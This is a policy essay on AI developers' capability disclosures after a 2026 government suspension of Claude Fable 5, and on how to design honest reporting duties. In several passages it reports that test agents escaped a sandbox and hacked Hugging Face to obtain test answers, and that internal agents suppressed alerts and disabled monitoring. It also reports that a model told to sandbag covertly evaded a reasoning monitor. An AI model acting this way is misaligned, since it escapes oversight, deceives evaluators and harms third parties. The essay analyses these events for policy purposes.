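On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord moves in the opposite direction from the June order.

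*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models it will help create. This is true of formal approvals, but officials had stopped one model and delayed another without a formal process. The reported terms of the Accord don't remove the export control powers that Commerce used in June.

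On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have its internal team and external auditor by the end of 2026. Board committees should meet by 31 January 2027, and the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by then. Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The companies also agreed under the Accord to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm during development, which is a stronger check.

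### What people predicted

Within days of the directive, online commenters predicted that developers would become less honest. One wrote that AI companies now had a reason to under-report capabilities or, worse, avoid testing for them. Another expected other companies to hide what their models could do, and thought the government might reverse course because models above Mythos's level would no longer seem worth the investment. Both based their predictions on incentives, much like those of the economic models, and neither pointed to a developer that had changed its behaviour.

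Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, analysts who favour light regulation, predicted instead that unexplained use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models" (quoted by thezvi). They argued that every model has flaws that need patching, so any lab could lose its product at any time. A slower release isn't necessarily less honest, and a developer could spend the extra weeks on more tests.

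Ball predicted in late June that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard, because officials didn't know what they would accept. This was too pessimistic, as Fable returned on 1 July and the government cleared GPT-5.6 a week later, well before the framework was finished. Ball did consider the government's underlying concern about catastrophic risk legitimate. His newsletter carries a disclaimer that it doesn't speak for OpenAI.

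Others welcomed at least part of what had happened. One commenter hoped the burden of proof would now shift to developers, since Anthropic had not shown that its safeguards were reliable enough. The commenter argued that outside testers had looked for universal jailbreaks, but nobody independent had certified that all the safeguards worked together. Transformer agreed that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears, and thought a licensing regime might be necessary, but called this one arbitrary. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

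If the burden of proof had moved, developers should test more, as drug companies do for the FDA. But drug companies know in advance what kind of evidence the FDA wants, and in June 2026 nobody had told AI developers what would be enough. Thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government's help, had not kept Fable online.

Both predictions could come partly true. Amazon's report concerned safeguards, so developers have a reason to test those thoroughly and write about them at length. But the report was alarming because of the capability behind the safeguards, and developers have a reason to be vaguer about that. Even a system card longer than the previous one would be consistent with this kind of suppression if it devoted more pages to safeguards and fewer to what the model can do without them.

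## What AI developers disclosed before and after June 2026

In September, after the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI publicly placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy and published detailed test results to support the rating. If the suspension had made developers more guarded, they should have become vaguer about what their models can do. OpenAI's disclosure is therefore the best evidence so far against the claim that discretionary licensing suppresses reporting, though it concerns one company that had other reasons to be open.

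### Danger levels from early 2025 to September 2026

Developers were already publishing alarming findings in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research tool, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such a statement is easier to interpret if the company has defined its danger levels in advance, as nine of the twelve companies METR compared had done by the end of 2025.

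The main warnings of 2026 were about hacking. In February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos and disclosed a significant leap in its hacking abilities before releasing it (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

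| Model | Release | Danger level declared | What the developer published about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | Close to helping novices make known biological threats | A finding about the tool without its safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | A safety report that also explained when extra safeguards were needed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | Too good at finding security flaws for general release | Detailed benchmark results |
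| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Unguarded version too risky for the public | Safeguard tests by two governments and private firms, including a substantial jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026, limited | High in cybersecurity | Tests of exploit writing and a new set of tests on AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement | Six automated hacking benchmarks, attacks on hardened software, and outside tests |

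The declared levels rose after June, but so did the models' abilities, so the rise alone is weak evidence of any change in candour. GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to classify as before or after, because OpenAI released it two weeks after the government moved against Fable but had probably finished most of the testing before that move.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It said so publicly the next day, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

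- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model was the first to pose such a risk under the company's policy. OpenAI released the model two days later and put the rating in the first lines of its *Safety overview* (2026).

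Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls, delayed parts of its development and release, and initially restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers got a product that might stop in the middle of legitimate work, because the new safeguards sometimes mistake it for misuse. A company that wanted to avoid these restrictions and delays could have called the evidence inconclusive and kept the rating at High.

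OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

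OpenAI also said that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine, might be inflated because the model could have seen these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

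OpenAI wrote a great deal about Astra's safeguards, and it also published hacking results for a version with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product and biology results for a version trained not to refuse. These disclosures did not fit one plausible prediction after June, that developers would write at length about safeguards and become vague about what a model can do without them. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into, which is reasonable while the flaws may remain unpatched.

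The prediction that companies would "slow-walk" new models was more accurate, since OpenAI delayed Astra. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes its added urgency about safeguards to the Hugging Face attack, Astra's possible Critical rating and rapid progress in its own research. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but fear of an export control letter isn't needed to explain the delay.

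### Retired tests and new thresholds

A company can also make a model look safer by changing the tests. OpenAI changed a good many for Astra.

In cybersecurity, it dropped the two tests it had used to identify High models, because newer models scored near the maximum on them. It also dropped a third evaluation. The replacements were harder, and the model got a worse rating, so this doesn't look like avoidance.

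The changes in biology are harder to judge. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model could help novices create known threats, and Astra exceeded the danger threshold on three. On one of those three, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. If OpenAI had wanted a low score, it could have reported only the 63%.

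OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra crossed the threshold, because they may now be too easy to show differences between models. If OpenAI retired them without replacements, a similar model would cross one threshold out of two instead of three out of four. OpenAI could then argue more easily for a lower rating, even though each retirement had a good technical reason.

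The company also changed its tests for Critical danger in biology, which includes the ability to help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. It kept one test, retired two and added three that use unpublished laboratory data. It set provisional thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing the thresholds was difficult.

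Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of the four tests. It came closest on the one OpenAI had kept, which involves making predictions about engineered viral shells. It scored 0.528 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600.

A developer that sets a threshold after seeing a model's score can always set it above that score. OpenAI says it had been working on replacements for the two retired tests before it began testing Astra. It also published Astra's results on the retired tests, which were 0% on one with a threshold of 30% and 11% on the other with a threshold of 90%. The old tests would therefore have led to the same rating.

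The 0% is odd, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6% on the same test. OpenAI's main criticism of the test was that a variable name revealed how many of the five proteins in each question were correct. That flaw should make the test easier, so it doesn't explain the lower score.

### What outside testers found

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking abilities before release. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

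OpenAI reported more dangerous capabilities in Astra than the outside tester Irregular did, which is the opposite of under-reporting. OpenAI may have exaggerated, but it is at least as likely that it tested the model more intensively. Its experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 copies of itself for more than a day, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Like any low score, an outside test that finds less than the developer did is weak evidence of anything, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities.

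SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, scored Astra at 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI reported 55.8% on virology questions from SecureBio, probably the same ones. The two organizations treat refusals differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that OpenAI made a weak effort in its testing.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra complied with a constraint on what that reasoning contained in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent. It didn't directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it made no claim about whether the model could be monitored overall.

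If an outside tester had found a dangerous ability that OpenAI missed, this would have shown that the company's test was inadequate, but not why. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given him access, so it was not trying to hide them. An outside tester's finding would suggest concealment only if other evidence, such as test logs or staff testimony, showed that the developer already knew about the problem.

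Agreement between a developer and outside testers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer decides which version they test and for how long. OpenAI also published the testers' results in its own system card, so readers have to trust that the company summarised them fairly.

Outside and internal testers also face the problem that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. It had no evidence that Astra had sandbagged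 unprompted, but an honest developer could now unknowingly report a falsely reassuring score.

### Other reasons to be open

SB 53's duty to publish risk assessments applied both before and after June, so it can't explain why OpenAI's warnings became more serious. But it could have kept the company from disclosing less. If so, the public record would not show the suppression, and any effect would appear first in choices the law leaves to the developer, such as which tests to run.

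Disclosing a dangerous capability can also be good publicity, as when a company that sells security tools announces that its model can break into a hardened browser. Publicity doesn't explain the less flattering disclosures as well. OpenAI told customers in the card's opening summary that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which few of them would have seen as a selling point.

Investors may also influence what developers disclose. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its material risks, and shareholders can sue over a serious omission. A developer planning such a sale has a reason to disclose bad news early, regardless of its view of regulators.

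The Hugging Face attack in July probably had the largest effect. Everyone in the industry knew that agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Astra wasn't involved, but a mild rating for a more capable successor would have been hard to believe.

These other reasons make the Astra declaration weaker evidence that OpenAI was being candid. Suppose an observer thought in August that there was a 50% chance OpenAI was holding back dangerous findings. Suppose also that a candid OpenAI had an 80% chance of declaring Astra Critical, and an OpenAI that was holding back had a 10% chance. The declaration would then lower the observer's estimated probability of suppression from 50% to 11%. If the Hugging Face attack raised that 10% chance to 40%, the estimate would fall only to 33%.

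OpenAI also had less to fear than a reader might infer from the word "Critical". Officials had held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks and then cleared it, and the company had reviewed a draft of the government's framework, so it may have expected another short delay at worst. Anthropic lost a product for more than two weeks, so its behaviour would be a better test of suppression. That test would require comparing what it published about each category of danger for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 with what it published for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

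Much of the relevant information is also private. OpenAI's card contains a summary of a longer internal report on safeguards, and in August the company said it would work with government agencies to test Astra. California receives summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, but Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't specify what they should say about internal use. A developer could therefore publish an impressive system card and still send the state very little. Charnock and colleagues also warn that admitting a model works with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention, and that making public summaries vaguer can't remove this risk.

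### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required models with this rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

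OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model rated High in cybersecurity could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced predecessor had already achieved the world's best results on tests of it.

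This happened four months before the Fable suspension, so it can't have been a reaction to that. OpenAI had also openly declared the dangerous capability, and the dispute was over what that declaration required. This suggests that a developer can keep an alarming rating while interpreting its requirements more narrowly. A comparison of system cards over time therefore needs to record both each rating and what it obliged the company to do.

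California hasn't published any figures on compliance. In 2026, the state Attorney General's office said it was monitoring whether the AI industry obeys California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The first annual totals of incident reports are due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still urging California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

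*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and most aren't frontier models. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. About half mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The study used keyword searches, so a mention doesn't mean that anyone ran a test.

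The study also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its developer had documented it, while cards from the same developer tended to resemble each other. Company habits seem to affect documentation more than public demand does. This is a reason to compare each developer's cards with its own earlier ones, since a change in the industry average could reflect only which companies released models that year.

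### How long incidents took to come out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

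No law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the facts with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require serious harm that the attack hadn't caused. The fourth covers deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, but exempts tests designed to provoke deception. The agents certainly bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this. The exemption arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited.

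Even if SB 53 had applied, California would not have learned much, because the law requires little more than the date and a short description. If OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, it would also have easily met the state's 15-day deadline.

The five days are the time between the victim's public statement and OpenAI's, which may differ from how long OpenAI had known. Because the victim spoke first, the case can't show whether OpenAI would have come forward on its own. Once Hugging Face was investigating, discovery was likely and staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI.

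An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal took longer to reach the authorities. The developer learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than a month later. Two cases can't establish a trend, and neither involved a report to an authority deciding whether to approve the model.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so it may not settle what SB 53 requires. No court has tested the allegations.

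California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. In its complaint against OpenAI, the office describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering" of public information, the company's own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop.

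OpenAI says it has been transparent. It published a technical report on the attack, commissioned and released an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had shared information with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

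If the allegations are true, they are evidence of under-reporting, but not that a licensor suppressed reporting, because Bonta can't refuse permission for a model. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A company facing such a claim has the usual reasons to let its lawyers decide what to hand over.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

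OpenAI may therefore have been open about some things and guarded about others that autumn. In September it published far more about Astra than the law required, but it was reporting on its own tests in its own words. The Attorney General was asking about incidents that OpenAI had not chosen to explain in detail.

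## How a reporting duty can be designed to keep reports honest

A duty to report results doesn't cover tests a developer skips, and heavy fines for hiding results can discourage testing, so lawmakers need several rules that work together. Most of the rules below make dangers harder to hide, and the last two limit what a government may do once a developer has reported one.

### A duty to test

A legal duty to test addresses skipped tests, and it also addresses weak ones if it includes a standard of effort. That standard has to specify which version of the model the testers use, what tools and computing power they have, and how long they keep trying. It can't be a score, because a low score can result from careless testing as well as from a model that lacks the capability.

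Of the rules in force, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to such a duty, but it binds only the companies that signed it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal law that would make companies test for risks including hacking, weapons, loss of control and progress towards AI that improves itself.

The main obstacle is that many of these tests have no agreed method. Khan (2026), in an annotated version of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that this is true even of tests for hacking and weapons capabilities. OpenAI would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, develop the methods with the companies it tests. Khan accepts that the centre needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish the methods, have them independently validated and keep final control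 of the text.

A legislature could start with hacking, where results are fairly easy to judge because an attack either works or fails. Uplift trials in biology would take longer. With any written standard, though, some testers will do only what it lists.

### Raw results and registered tests

If developers must submit raw results, officials can check whether a developer's summary softens them. The EU already receives some of this material. Khan suggests that American developers file a confidential, unredacted version of each published report with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

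The main drawback of collecting transcripts of successful attacks is the security risk. Each transcript is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack, so an office that stored hundreds of them would attract spies. Officials could instead read the most dangerous ones on the developer's premises.

A developer can still choose the wording of its summary. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would make executives sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Those executives would be personally responsible for false statements, though an optimistic opinion would still be hard to prosecute.

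Registering tests in advance makes it harder for a developer to withhold results. The developer tells the regulator which tests it will run, on which version of the model, and which measure will count as the main result. If a result doesn't arrive, the regulator knows to ask for it. Drug companies already do this with clinical trials they intend to use in an application, but the state laws on frontier models don't require it.

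Registration suits AI less well than medicine, because testers often learn most by trying things they hadn't planned. If every attempt needed a form, they would try fewer things. A law could require registration only for the main tests and let developers log unplanned ones within a few days. A developer might still run a test privately first and register it only if it went well. Random checks of the developer's computing logs would catch some of these tests, and employees might report others.

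### Testers whom the developer does not hire

Outside testing addresses weak tests and softened reports only if the developer can't replace the testers. In Gujarat, auditors became far more accurate after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit, but the developers still hire them. California recently passed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and another that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

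Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. The US government relies on private assessors to check the security of the cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a government agency could test their models directly. An agency could also use classified information more easily than private auditors could. Representative Josh Gottheimer similarly says that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

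Some proposals would put examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would station federal examiners at the most advanced developers, with full access to facilities and models. It borrows the idea from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who watches the work can see that a test is getting too little time, which nobody can see from a finished report.

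Embedded examiners are expensive, however, and may come to share the views of the company staff they work with or hope to be hired by the company. Khan notes that a credible government evaluator has to recruit from the frontier companies, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. That makes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs important.

### Employees who speak up

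Whistleblower protection mostly addresses withheld results. California already protects some employees, and Khan considers this protection one of the easiest provisions to copy into federal law, because American financial law has well-tested examples to follow. But OpenAI's proposal would protect people who report "severe risks" without defining the term, which would make a retaliation case hard to win.

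A better law would also protect contractors and anyone who reports that a required test never took place. It could pay them too. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, a person who brings a successful case normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Rewards on this scale might encourage some false alarms or lead a nervous developer to tell fewer employees about its tests.

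### Penalties and safe harbours

Fines can deter developers from withholding results. The earlier reporting condition implies that if a regulator discovers one in five hidden results, the fine needs to be about five times what the developer gains by hiding one. EU fines depend on a company's turnover, which may have little to do with that gain.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that defrauds the government pays three times the loss, a multiple that isn't based on the odds of detection. A court can reduce this to double if the company hands over everything it knows within 30 days. A reporting law for AI could copy both the multiple and the reduction, but any multiple would be a guess because nobody knows the real chance of detection.

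Safe harbours reduce what a developer loses by reporting, which makes testing less risky and gives the developer less reason to withhold results. The American chemicals programme and Danish aviation both lowered penalties for people who came forward, and received many more reports. For AI, a safe harbour could waive fines for noticing a danger late, provided the developer reports it within a few days of finding it. It shouldn't waive the safeguards the model needs. A narrow safe harbour that still let injured people sue would be consistent with OpenAI's proposal, which rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm.

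Australia may show how much governments care about keeping reports honest. In November 2026 it announced a new regulator and mandatory incident reporting for frontier developers. On the same day it accepted a recommendation to explore protections for people who report incidents and near misses. But the announcement itself did not address limits on how officials could use the reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

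Safe harbours can protect careless companies. A short deadline helps, because it limits the benefit to developers that report before anyone else finds out.

### Confidentiality

Keeping reports confidential gives developers less reason to withhold or soften results. A developer can describe a weakness more frankly if its competitors, customers and attackers won't see the report. Danish pilots reported much less after the press gained access to their reports. The state AI laws exempt reports from public records requests, but let officials pass some of them to other government bodies.

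Secrecy has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't tell whether the regulator did anything with the report. De Mooy suggests keeping specific technical findings secret while disclosing that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. The government would also publish yearly statistics and give prompt notice whenever it restricted a model. If the reviewers failed to publish this information, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal.

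### Keeping reports away from the licensor

Confidentiality rules usually stop information from leaving the government, but a developer that fears a licensor also needs limits on how that information moves within the government.

The closest American precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and banking to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious hack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Many of these companies have a regulator that could punish them for poor security. The act therefore bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate or take enforcement action against the company that reported it.

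This use restriction has several limits:

- A regulator can use a report if it lets companies file with CISA to satisfy its own reporting rules.
- Officials can draw on reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.
- They can use a report to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm.
- If a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, CISA can pass what it receives to prosecutors and regulators.

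The subpoena rule gives companies a reason to come forward, since those that wait for a subpoena may lose the protection. Because of the word "solely", a regulator that also learns of the hack from a newspaper or its own inspection can act on what it learned there.

CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed the act's 18-month deadline to finalize it. In June 2026, Khan observed that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The reporting duty doesn't begin until the final rule takes effect, so at that point there was no evidence that the act's carefully written restriction makes companies more candid.

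Copying the restriction word for word into an AI law would be a mistake. Unlike a hacked company, which reports what a criminal did to it, an AI developer reports what its own product can do, and a licensor that couldn't use those reports at all would have to decide without the best evidence. An AI law should instead let officials use a report to decide which published safeguards the reported model needs, but not to fine the developer for finding the danger late, cancel its government contracts or restrict its other models.

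The reports should also go to a body separate from the one that can block a release. OpenAI's proposal appears to do this, because CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release. But CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, and the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline. Developers would have good reason to doubt that two offices of the same department are separate. A body outside the department, with its own budget and a legal ban on sharing reports for other purposes, would be more convincing.

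Britain has a separation of this kind, largely because its evaluator has few powers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in the country's rules. Developers may be frank with such an evaluator, but they can decline to cooperate.

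### When a report shows a grave danger

If a report showed that a model on sale could shut down power grids, no government would leave the model running just because the official who read the report worked for the wrong agency, and none should. Barriers between agencies can also do harm by accident. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations and failed to share information about a future hijacker.

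The usual reply is an emergency exception, which the 2022 act already has. An exception for AI would need tight limits, because officials could describe almost any alarming model as an emergency. The law could require an imminent risk of mass casualties or of serious damage to essential services. A named official would have to sign the order and state the reasons, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under this rule, the government might still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but it would have had to persuade a judge to extend the order beyond 26 June.

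Another reply is that the restriction applies only to the report, so the licensor can still examine the model and act if its own testers find the same danger. This gives developers limited reassurance, because the reporting office could quietly tell those testers exactly where to look. The licensor should have to record why it ran each test, so that a court could check its reasons.

Supporters of use restrictions can also argue that AI developers may report less to a government that is completely free to act on what they report. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much information developers hold back. It would be reckless to weaken an emergency power much based on this argument alone.

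### Binding the licensor

Legislators can also leave the reports with the licensor and restrict its decisions. De Mooy proposes the most complete set of restrictions and considers pre-release security review reasonable in principle.

**Published thresholds.** The government would publish which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence it needs, though the test questions could remain classified. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the model will face review. Knowing the thresholds would make honest reporting less risky for developers.

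The law can set a deadline for the government's decision and let the developer release the model if the government hasn't decided by then. Large mergers in the US already work roughly like this. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then complete the merger unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait, or get a court to stop it.

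Khan criticises release by default in OpenAI's proposal because a model would go on sale just when the evaluators were too busy to examine it. One suggested remedy is a time-limited extension. Another would be to release the model by default, but with the safeguards that the published rules attach to the reported danger. This would prevent a slow licensor from blocking a model indefinitely, while ensuring that a developer couldn't escape all restrictions by waiting. The review period should start only when the report is complete, because otherwise developers could gain by sending the worst evidence last.

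The licensor could be required to choose from a fixed list of outcomes. De Mooy lists five: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to get more evidence, and restriction under a named legal authority. The licensor would have to justify its choice in writing, by reference to published standards. This would make it harder to invent a motive afterwards, which was the danger the Supreme Court described in *Lakewood*.

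A developer could appeal the decision to another government authority and would learn what it had to do to get the restriction lifted. But appeals take time, and a model loses value quickly. The judges or officials hearing them would also need access to classified evidence and enough technical help to understand it.

### How the proposals of 2026 compare

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a system modelled on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test the largest models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Khan, the essay appeared eight days after OpenAI's proposal of 2 June. It therefore came two days before the government used a different power against Anthropic's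 own models.

Bills in Congress have moved in the same direction. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

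| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | Limits on its discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency or private testers it authorises | Yes | Four kinds of risk only; protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, without details |
| OpenAI | CAISI | No | Developer can release if the evaluation is late |
| De Mooy | Government reviewers | Yes, under a named legal authority | Published thresholds, time limit with release by default, written reasons, appeal |
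| Center for American Progress | Not specified | Yes, temporarily | Mandatory disclosure, court review, possibly an override by Congress |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Published hazard levels, each with its own safeguards |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Generally, through its recommendations | 30 days plus 30; developer can release if the review is late |

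Amodei recognises the problem of arbitrary decisions but doesn't say how to prevent them. The Center for American Progress relies heavily on the courts. They could help a developer after a bad decision but, as in *Lakewood*, would need published standards to judge the decision by.

*A Safety and Security Framework* makes the consequences of reporting easier to predict. It gives the government six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. But it includes no time limit or appeal. Its penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks appear in a part about military and intelligence uses, so they might not apply to a developer with no defence work.

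OpenAI's proposal gives developers the least to fear from the evaluator. Khan thinks that is acceptable for most risks but a serious weakness for catastrophic ones, because publishing a warning doesn't stop the release and suing afterwards doesn't undo the harm. The proposal also wouldn't by itself remove the export control powers the government used in June. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in which system Congress chooses, and both have far more experience with these tests than most legislators.

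None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but it remains unclear what form their work on AI will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The case for keeping some discretion
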